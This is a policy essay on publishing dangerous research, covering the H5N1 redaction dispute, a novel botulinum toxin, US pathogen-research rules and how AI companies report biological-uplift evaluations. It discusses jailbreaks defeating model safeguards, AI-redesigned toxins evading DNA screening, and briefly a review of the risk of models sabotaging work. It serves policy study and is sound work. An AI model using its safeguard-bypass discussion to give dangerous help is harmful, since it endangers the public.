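H5N1 rarely infected people or spread between them, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Scientists did not know whether it could spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison showed that it could. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. According to *A bio-objects approach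 to biosecurity*, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any government panel had reviewed them.

US officials consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a board of outside experts that advises the government on research others could misuse but has no power to stop a paper. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on December 20, reports that the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department passed this recommendation on to the authors and editors as a request.

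The board's members, who had been unanimous, explained their reasoning the next month in a *Science* article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the basic result would be enough to warn governments and judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". They did not estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the details, so readers could not tell how much their judgment depended on the size of the worst case.

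Laboratories that track flu in birds and people might need the redacted details, so the government also promised to set up a secure way to share them with anyone who had a legitimate need. Meanwhile, on January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which ended up lasting a year.

### Why redaction failed

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they included Fouchier, Kawaoka, a member of the NSABB and representatives of the US institute that had funded the work. Others came from countries where the virus was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security.

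The participants then considered how sharing would work. Someone would have to hold the details, decide who qualified, send them securely to laboratories in many countries and keep them confidential, all under different national laws. Nobody had a system that could do this, and the participants did not think anyone could build one quickly. Some also pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could guess the missing details. The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. It preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety. Most of the participants were flu and public health experts, who could be expected to give surveillance plenty of weight.

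The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised papers, unpublished data on the virus in nature and a classified briefing. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority now believed that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States held back information they needed. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the research.

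Besides the new data, board member Ken Berns gives another reason for the change in *One Study, Two Paths*: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because no good international mechanism existed and no agency would take on the job. Kawaoka gave a third in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He thought the authors had convinced the board that viruses already circulating needed few changes to spread this way, which made the work more urgent for public health.

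Berns's explanation makes sense even if nobody's view of the danger had changed. The board had recommended redaction with sharing, an option that did not yet exist. Suppose full publication would bring 10 units of benefit and 6 of harm, a net gain of 4, and redaction with sharing would bring 9 of benefit and 2 of harm, a net gain of 7. Redaction with sharing is then the best choice. If sharing turns out to be impossible, redaction alone brings perhaps 3 of benefit and 1 of harm, a net gain of 2, and full publication becomes the best choice.

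The US health secretary accepted the new advice on April 20. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### The Dutch export license

American officials could only advise, but the Dutch government claimed the power to stop Fouchier's paper. European Union rules require a license to send certain information about dangerous pathogens outside the EU, and the government argued that this covered sending the revised paper to Science, in Washington. Fouchier applied under protest and received a license in April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that he had never needed one. A district court ruled against it in 2013, finding that the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply to the work. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a license.

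According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), researchers can free unclassified, unrestricted results from the main American export rules for commercial and dual-use items by making them public, however sensitive they are. The rules also do not apply when Americans share information with each other inside the United States. Two lawyers told the Academies that export controls are therefore poorly suited to managing sensitive life sciences research, and that applying them to privately generated results could violate the constitutional right to free speech.

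A license requirement at least lets the government enforce its decision, but it comes as late as journal review does and depends on where the author works. If the Dutch government had refused a license, Kawaoka's paper could still have appeared.

### A toxin that seemed untreatable

In 2013, researchers at California's public health department reported what looked like the first new type of botulinum toxin in four decades, found in a baby with botulism. These toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and antitoxin is the only drug that reduces the severity of the illness. In the first tests, existing antitoxins did not neutralize the new toxin. After consulting several federal agencies, the researchers published their report with the journal's agreement to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, which they planned to withhold until a treatment was available.

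Later tests were more reassuring. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that the toxin is a hybrid of two known types and that existing antitoxins neutralize it, though much less efficiently than they neutralize the standard toxins. According to *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, the first team failed to neutralize the toxin even with a large excess of one research antitoxin, but a combination later worked. By 2016, in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, Pellett, Tepp and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were calling the toxin FA because it is a hybrid of types F and A.

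Withholding the sequence was reasonable on the evidence available in 2013. The researchers could still release it later, whereas publication would have been irreversible, and doctors could learn of the threat without it. Withholding was also easier than with H5N1, because only a few specialist laboratories needed the sequence.

But the main reason for secrecy was the claim that no antitoxin worked, and secrecy made that claim harder to check. Outsiders could not compare the gene with those of known toxins, which is how scientists recognized the toxin as a hybrid. Researchers who withhold a finding on early evidence should therefore get the material to an independent laboratory quickly and ask it to test the claim that justifies the secrecy. They should also set a date to reconsider, rather than waiting "until a treatment exists," because one may exist already.

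### Surveillance, misuse and accidents

Fouchier's main argument for publishing the details was that countries could look for the same mutations in the field. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes him as saying that countries that found them "should act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks." The NSABB's majority added that the data might help officials choose vaccine strains and decide how much vaccine to stockpile.

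The six dissenters on the board doubted that these benefits would come soon. They argued that the virus might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, and that watching for the published mutations could distract people from more important ones. They also argued that surveillance systems were too slow to spot a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. This is a strong objection, because a list of mutations helps only if someone samples the right birds, reads the genes in time and has the means to respond. The objection applies less to vaccine planning, which does not depend on catching an outbreak in its first days.

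Fouchier argued that terrorists would not attempt such difficult work when much easier methods of attack were available. That is probably true of most small groups, but the argument is less convincing for a government with good laboratories, and it weakens as the techniques get easier. It also addresses only the difficulty of an attack, whereas the board was worried about a pandemic that could be far worse than anything the easier methods would cause.

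*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that in 2011 the board worried that others might repeat the experiments unsafely, but that accidents were a secondary concern. In 2014, NIH and the CDC reported a series of lapses in their own laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated and had let H5N1 contaminate cultures of a mild flu virus. They had also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. A group of scientists then called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was safe and essential and that its benefits were hard to predict. Imperiale and Casadevall observe that over the decade the debate moved largely from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety.

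Redacting a paper does little to prevent accidents. It may stop a careless laboratory from copying the work, but the virus could still escape from the original laboratory.

Critics also say that publication review comes too late. By the time the NSABB saw the H5N1 papers, the viruses existed, laboratory staff and journal reviewers knew the methods, and Fouchier had spoken in Malta. Today an author can also post a draft online before any editor sees it. The board accepted the point in March 2012 and wrote that institutions should deal with such risks early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready.

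Late review still has some value. In 2012 it gave officials several months to consider the danger and prompted the researchers to clarify what they had found. Some dangerous results are also unexpected, as when the botulinum researchers were investigating a sick baby, and no review of their plans would have predicted what they found.

### Moving review earlier

Experts had recommended earlier review well before the H5N1 dispute. In 2004 a US National Research Council committee chaired by the biologist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. Imperiale and Casadevall credit the report with introducing the term "dual use" to this debate. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began and recommended a national advisory board, which became the NSABB. It left decisions about publication to scientists and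 journals.

The US government adopted a general policy only in March 2012, on the day the NSABB began its second meeting. The government has replaced or added to that policy several times since.

| Policy | What it covers | Who applies the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report (2004, a proposal) | Seven kinds of experiment | Local biosafety committees, with hard cases going to a national one |
| 2012 policy | Work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins that could have any of seven listed effects, if others could directly misuse the results | The funding agency, joined by research institutions under a 2014 policy |
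| 2017 framework | Work reasonably expected to create an enhanced pathogen that is likely to spread widely among people and likely to make them seriously ill | The health department, above the agency that wants to fund the work |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of pathogens and effects, plus work that could enhance a pathogen's pandemic potential | The researcher and her institution, then the funding agency, with department-level review of the pandemic category |
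| 2026 policy | Work with any biological agent that could lead to any of seven outcomes and cause "significant negative societal consequences" | The researcher and her institution, then a single independent body that advises the funding agency |

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains how these tests work. The 2012 policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments because it listed both the virus and experiments that make a pathogen easier to spread. If a project met the test, the agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and agree on a plan to reduce the risks, which could include how and when the researchers would publish. But a list misses any danger its writers did not foresee, and the policy held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as work with much smaller risks.

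After the accidents of 2014, the government stopped funding certain experiments on flu and two coronaviruses while it wrote stricter rules. The 2017 framework was based on the pathogen a project would create, whatever the researchers started with. A project also had to meet eight principles, one of which was that the new pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a pathogen would probably never arise outside the laboratory, studying it protects nobody, and it could cause an outbreak only through a failure of the research itself. He criticizes the 2024 policy for dropping the principle and relying on a general comparison of risks and benefits.

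Some researchers objected that they cannot "reasonably anticipate" the result of an experiment they have not done. Epstein answers that any review before an experiment must rely on prediction, and that it would be absurd to finish a project to find out whether it should have begun.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the order targeted work that makes pathogens more dangerous. The replacement came more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026.

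The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, if the consequences could be severe. Work that only might have that potential can still be funded after an independent body reviews it. Researchers must declare in writing whether their project falls into either category, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

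The definition of severe consequences expressly includes an information hazard, so a project could be ineligible because of what its results would reveal. The 2026 policy addresses manuscripts in much less detail. It suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review for such work, and a project's safety plan may require researchers to alert a journal before they submit.

Critics mostly object to the breadth of the new rules. The American Society for Microbiology said they would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Martonicz (2026) reports similar warnings from infectious disease experts in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* Even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will confuse researchers,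 according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy excludes outcomes that experts would call technically possible but highly unlikely, but this still leaves much room for disagreement, and a cautious researcher facing a five-year penalty may drop harmless work.

The US government gave agencies until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to create review committees. The May 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place. In early December 2026, the new policy had formally replaced the 2024 one, but its last deadline was still six weeks away.

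### How often review changes or stops a paper

Journals and review bodies have rarely blocked a paper because of its risks. Philip Campbell, then editor of Nature, told the National Academies that six papers in 2015 and 2016 had needed a technical risk assessment and that the journal had rejected none of them because of those risks. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed only six manuscripts between 2004 and 2017. It asked for major cuts to the two H5N1 papers, but both appeared in full. In 2005 a US health official asked PNAS not to publish a mathematical model of a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply. The journal delayed the paper for a few weeks and then published it.

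Nature decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Campbell argued that other scientists cannot check or build on a paper with its central data missing. He also asked who would hold and release the data, questions the WHO meeting had been unable to resolve.

Review before funding has had more effect on the few projects that reached it. The health department considered four proposals under the 2017 framework, according to Epstein. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of the third and turned down the fourth.

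These numbers could mean that dangerous work is rare or that reviewers miss it, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. A survey of biosafety professionals suggests the second. Of 361 respondents, 63 said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogen the 2017 framework covers. Several may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition, but four reviews in seven years still looks low.

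Journals may also miss such papers because few people know how to recognize them. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who served on the NSABB, told the National Academies that neither editors nor peer reviewers have the right training. Another biologist said that few of his colleagues had heard of the board's work. The figures also leave out authors who cut a detail themselves or never submitted a paper, so review may influence more work than it stops.

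### What AI researchers can and cannot borrow

The H5N1 case gives AI researchers a good reason to set up controlled sharing before they need it. Officials tried to invent a system in a few weeks, with two finished papers waiting, and failed. Before they have any results, researchers planning a hazardous AI study can decide who will hold the details and who may see them, much as managed access was arranged for a 2025 protein-design paper before publication. Their task may also be easier, because the bird flu details were useful to laboratories in dozens of countries, whereas often only the developer needs the full text of a jailbreak.

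The WHO group's remark about guessing the missing parts also applies to AI. Removing a method from a report gives little protection if any competent reader can reconstruct it, and readers can now ask an AI model for help. The botulinum case is relevant too, because a first measurement of what a model can do may be too high or too low.

Reviewing research before it starts is harder to copy for AI. A virology experiment can create a dangerous pathogen, so refusing to fund the experiment can keep that pathogen from existing. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually measures something a model can already do, so canceling it leaves the ability in place and undetected. The "No Blue Sky" principle would make sense for a project that trains a dangerous model in order to study it, but not for testing a model that the public already uses.

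The American rules also work mainly through federal grants, which most leading AI developers do not need. Epstein points out that executive policy cannot cover privately funded research unless a law authorizes it. The new review body has 90 days to judge a proposal, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model that someone wanted to test.

Research that combines AI and biology falls partly outside the 2026 policy. The rules apply to a scientist who wants to build a dangerous organism designed by a computer model. They do not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor the field.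 Imperiale and a colleague, David Relman, had warned the National Academies about this kind of gap years earlier, using the milk supply paper as their example. The work for that paper required no laboratory, and they noted that people who do such modeling usually work outside the settings that biosafety committees oversee and know little about the rules.

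## Reporting biological uplift and other dangerous-capability results

US rules on risky pathogen research don't cover most work done only on computers, so companies and universities that measure what AI models can do in biology have to decide largely for themselves what to publish. The AI industry has drafted some guidance, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to disclose part of what they find.

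### What an evaluation produces

An uplift trial produces two success rates, one for people using the model and one for people without it. The underlying data are the participants' backgrounds, the tasks, and a record of what people typed and how the model answered. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises used to score the model, often alongside a score for human experts. Its underlying data are the questions, the correct answers and the model's answers.

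Evaluators also make choices about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. They might give it search tools, train it further or try many different prompts. Most evaluations rest on a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help.

Some of these parts would help an attacker much more than others. The table's last column shows how widely the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would normally share each part, according to its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

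| Part | What an honest reader learns | What an attacker could gain | Who would normally see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | How dangerous the model is | Whether the model is worth trying | The public |
| Participant profile | Whom the result applies to | Very little | The public |
| Tasks | Whether the test resembles a real threat | A list of the steps that matter | The public for harmless examples, a few insiders for private question sets |
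| Elicitation method | Whether the testers tried hard enough | A way to get more out of the model | Trusted experts |
| Threat model | Why the test matters | The outline of a plan | Trusted experts |
| Raw outputs | Whether the scoring was fair | The dangerous answers themselves | No entry in the Forum's list |

Raw outputs are the hardest to deal with, because the best evidence that a model gave dangerous help is the help itself.

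### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum based its tiers on discussions among experts, and the tiers reflect the early thinking of its members, who build the models. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and established researchers. Tier 3 is for the few parties responsible for controlling the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a national security agency. Information should reach a wider tier only if there is high confidence that sharing it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

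Suppose a company tests a model on 200 private questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory. It would tell the public what it wanted to find out, which model it tested, how the model and human experts scored, and what the test could not show. It would also publish one example question with the name of the virus removed. Trusted experts would see the full threat model, a detailed analysis of the results, and the methods used to improve the model's performance. The 200 questions and any specific weakness the testers found would stay in Tier 3. The company could share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. If it had used a public benchmark instead, it would publish the methods and results in full.

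The experts disagreed most about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their methods, since a low score means little if the testers barely tried, but there was not enough agreement to put the methods in Tier 1. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing the hours spent or the general approach, such as giving the model tools. That seems a sensible minimum, because readers can discount a result if they know the team spent 2 hours on the model rather than 200, and the information is of no use to an attacker.

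A weakness of the scheme is that Tier 2 mixes methods too sensitive to publish safely with methods that are merely proprietary, such as a benchmark the company built for itself. A reader cannot tell why something was left out unless the company says so.

### When the tier depends on the result

For 8 of the Forum's 18 kinds of information, disclosure depends on the test result. For example, the model's name is normally public, but the Forum would withhold it if the test revealed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. The Forum also says that evaluators should name a model that is already on sale, so that outside security experts can help. These two rules conflict when a model on sale has such a weakness. Evaluators could resolve the conflict by following software practice, telling the developer first and naming the model once there is a fix.

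Some of the experts also argued for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Records of a model failing at a task are of little use to an attacker, so there is less to hide. People also rely on the claim, which a developer may use to justify releasing a model with lighter safeguards. But a model can fail a test because the test was too short, the questions were unclear or the testers did not know how to use the model, and outsiders can find such mistakes only if they can see how the test worked. If the result instead shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, a developer can publish little beyond the overall level of risk, and most readers will accept a company's bad news about its own product.

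This argument supports publishing the methods and the amount of effort more than publishing the tasks, because someone could take a list of tasks that this year's model fails and try them on next year's model.

A drawback of disclosing more about good results is that people can learn to infer danger from missing details. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models cross a danger threshold, and developers withhold the details for all 20. If they also withhold the details for 8 of the 80 safer models, someone who sees a report without details can infer a 71% chance (20 ÷ 28) that the model is dangerous. If they withhold them for 40 of the 80, the chance falls to 33% (20 ÷ 60), but half of the reassuring claims then go unchecked.

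Leaving out details reveals little if every report states the overall level of risk, as the Forum recommends, because readers then already know that the model is dangerous. Selective omissions reveal more. If a report names the field of biology for five tests but not for a sixth, readers will guess that the sixth had a dangerous result. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding before a test which parts they will publish, and departing from that plan only for a hazard they did not foresee.

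In practice, silence has often been too ambiguous to reveal much. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published safety results, and how OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. For weeks, neither attackers nor the public could tell whether Google had tested its model or whether the model had dangerous abilities. When companies often publish late for mundane reasons, a company with an alarming result can also delay without attracting attention.

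### A benchmark with private answers

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well models solve practical problems in virology laboratories. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three benchmarks AI companies use most often for this purpose. The questions are hard to answer by searching online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, even on questions in their own specialties. In 2025 the best model outscored 94% of the experts.

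SecureBio reduced the hazard by writing the test without explicitly hazardous material. It then published the design and the scores but not the answers. Keeping answers private also protects the measurement. In Zhang and colleagues' uplift study, which used eight benchmarks, some participants found questions from two benchmarks other than SecureBio's posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data early for one of those benchmarks.

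Companies that use the test then have to decide how much to say about their results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its evaluation used only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no images, and that experts scored 21.1% on those. It warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. It also used a benchmark about pathogens that biosecurity experts had chosen for their potential as weapons, and described the topics in general terms, such as tissue culture and troubleshooting. The human score for that benchmark comes from experts who each answered only questions in their own field, so it is not directly comparable with the model's. None of these details helps an attacker, and without them a reader could easily misjudge the model.

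### A trial that found little uplift

Hong and colleagues had to decide how to publish a mostly reassuring result, that novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without it. A ten-person advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorized it. The board included one person from each of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had built the models in the trial.

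The team named the models, said that their safety classifiers were off, described each task with its pass mark, and released its analysis plan and code. The released materials do not include the participants' conversations with the models. The team still disclosed much more than the Forum's own guidance suggests, which is to keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks. The trial's design made disclosure easier, because the participants worked with harmless materials and the tasks, even combined, would not produce anything dangerous.

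This openness matters because "no significant difference" can mean that the model didn't help or that the trial was too small to tell. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is consistent with anything from a 76% cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Across all five tasks pooled together, the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

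The full paper supports only the claim that these models probably did not make novices much more than two and a half times as likely to succeed, but someone who read only the headline might conclude that the models were safe. The paper also warns against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never showed the models a picture of their work, so people with more practice might have got more help.

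The unreleased conversations are also valuable evidence. The team analyzed them and found that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Letting other researchers analyze such records and publish only their conclusions is a reasonable compromise.

### A study that found a large one

Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices work on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI did far better than those without. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts.

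The paper acknowledges that publishing its findings creates an attention hazard, because it tells people with little training that a chatbot could take them to an expert's level. It argues for publishing anyway, because concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who write rules and design safeguards. It gives combined results and leaves out operational detail.

On the whole, this looks like the right decision. Companies had already warned publicly that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons, so the added attention was probably small. The numbers gave policymakers firmer evidence than a company's warning. Readers could also use them to correct the headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

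Some claims are harder for readers to check. The paper's summary says 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. The main text says only that they gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker claim because some may have had trouble and not mentioned it. Readers would need to see the conversations to find out. The paper also suggests that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals. Developers may find that useful, but the tactic becomes less effective once attackers have read about it.

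### Managed access for a protein-design study

In fall 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that safety checks would miss it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts how Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of altered versions of toxins such as ricin on a computer and tested them with two large DNA suppliers. The software did not flag them. Because the study was done on computers, it did not establish that the altered toxins would work.

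The team first had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, whose employer makes screening software, joined to help with the repair. The group reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. For such people, Beal said, there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

The researchers then followed the software model of coordinated disclosure. They worked confidentially for ten months with suppliers, biosecurity groups and policymakers, and delayed publication until improved software was widely used. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says companies around the world have adopted the changes.

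The paper appeared in Science on October 2, 2025. The team had consulted government agencies and international biosecurity organizations about how much to include. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The researchers published the findings and gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biological safety nonprofit. Scientists who want the material must give their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. The material is divided into levels by hazard, so an applicant may receive only part of it.

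Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material once the risk subsides, another organization can take over if IBBIS closes, and an endowment from Microsoft pays for the work indefinitely. The authors had a host, a review process and money in place before the paper came out, whereas officials in the H5N1 dispute could not find anyone to hold and share the redacted details. Microsoft believes Science was the first leading journal to formally endorse such a system.

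The main drawback is that researchers whom the committee does not know may wait longer or have to prove more. The account of the system's success also comes from the company that created it. Figures on how many people have applied, how many got access and how long it took would show whether outside scientists can check the work in practice.

Others want to extend managed access beyond single papers. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), researcher Jassi Pannu says that legitimate scientists should be able to get hazardous biological data, but that nobody should post it for anonymous download. She also notes that AI developers have no expert guidance on which data is dangerous, so they have to guess. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello's proposal to apply similar controls to biological AI tools, with stricter terms for riskier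 tools.

### Results before and after safeguards

A model's score also depends on whether its safeguards were on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI in early 2025, argues that companies should report results with safeguards on and off. Testing without safeguards shows what a model could do if someone got past them or stole its weights. Testing with safeguards shows how well they work against people trying to defeat them.

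Suppose one model can answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and its safeguards let through 5% of requests. Another can answer only 20% of the questions, and its safeguards let through 20% of requests. If the two rates are independent, each model gives a useful answer to 4% of requests. A report that covered only tests with the safeguards on would make the two models look equally safe. But if someone found a universal jailbreak, the first model would answer 80% of the questions and the second 20%.

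FAR.AI illustrated the point with four then-current models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured their knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. It then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
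|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The first column alone doesn't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, and the second alone doesn't distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models are now old, and the paper describes the exercise as a demonstration, not a safety assessment, but the results still show why a single score can mislead.

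Companies' reporting practices varied at the time. OpenAI reported results for versions of o1 that seldom refused and for versions with safeguards. Anthropic reported only the first kind of result for Claude, and Google reported only the second kind for its models. Meta said only that it had not detected meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

Researchers can also mix the two measurements by accident. On one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer, which made refusals look like a lack of knowledge. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with classifiers off, while most of Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards, so the two studies differ in safeguards as well as tasks.

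The Frontier Model Forum puts overall risk levels before and after safeguards in its public tier. That seems right, even though publishing both shows attackers how much they would gain from a jailbreak. Attackers can already guess that the strongest models are the most useful, but without the published levels, customers and regulators cannot tell how much a model's safety depends on its safeguards.

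### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training, to publish a report by the time they release each new or substantially changed model. Every developer must state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The bill prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith.

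A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The public safety ground clearly covers information hazards. Describing a redaction can itself create a small hazard, since readers of "we removed two pages on one pathogen" learn where the company found something. This is presumably why the law lets the developer be vague.

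New York's version is almost identical on these points. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to publish a proper report or misleads the public faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

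Both states also require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records laws, so the state could learn about a dangerous unreleased model months before the public does. This arrangement resembles the Forum's third tier.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories give the AI Office reports on individual models, along with safety frameworks that describe how the developer identifies and limits severe risks. Under the code, they should publish summaries when this is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove sensitive material. The regulator therefore sees much more than the public does, whereas the American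 state laws start from a public document.

None of these rules guarantees an informative report. A summary can be as short as a paragraph, and neither state requires results both with and without safeguards. Publishing only the more reassuring results might count as misleading, but a court would have to decide. The reports also depend on the companies' own frameworks, which are often vague. If a company promises only to avoid "severe" risk, readers can hardly tell whether a result breaks the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

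The European code has a similar gap. It calls for "state of the art" methods of modeling risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what those methods are. The paper recommends tiered disclosure together with independent evaluation, so that someone outside the company can examine information withheld from the public.

### Outside readers for redacted reports

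Redactions are hard to trust because the company that chooses them might be embarrassed by what it removes. Peter Wildeford, a cofounder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Keeping the full text for five years helps investigators after something has gone wrong, but not people who read the report on the day of release.

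An outside reviewer can partly make up for redactions by reading the full report and telling the public what kind of material is missing. Suppose a company removes 6 pages out of 40. The reviewer might state that 5 of them name pathogens or quote the model's answers, that the sixth contains only commercial information, and that none of them contradicts the published conclusions. Readers still could not read those pages, but they would know that someone with no stake in the product had checked them.

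METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI later hired to audit the Hugging Face breach, has published reviews of company risk reports. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage people's work. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. Such public disagreement is reassuring because it suggests that the company did not control what the reviewer wrote.

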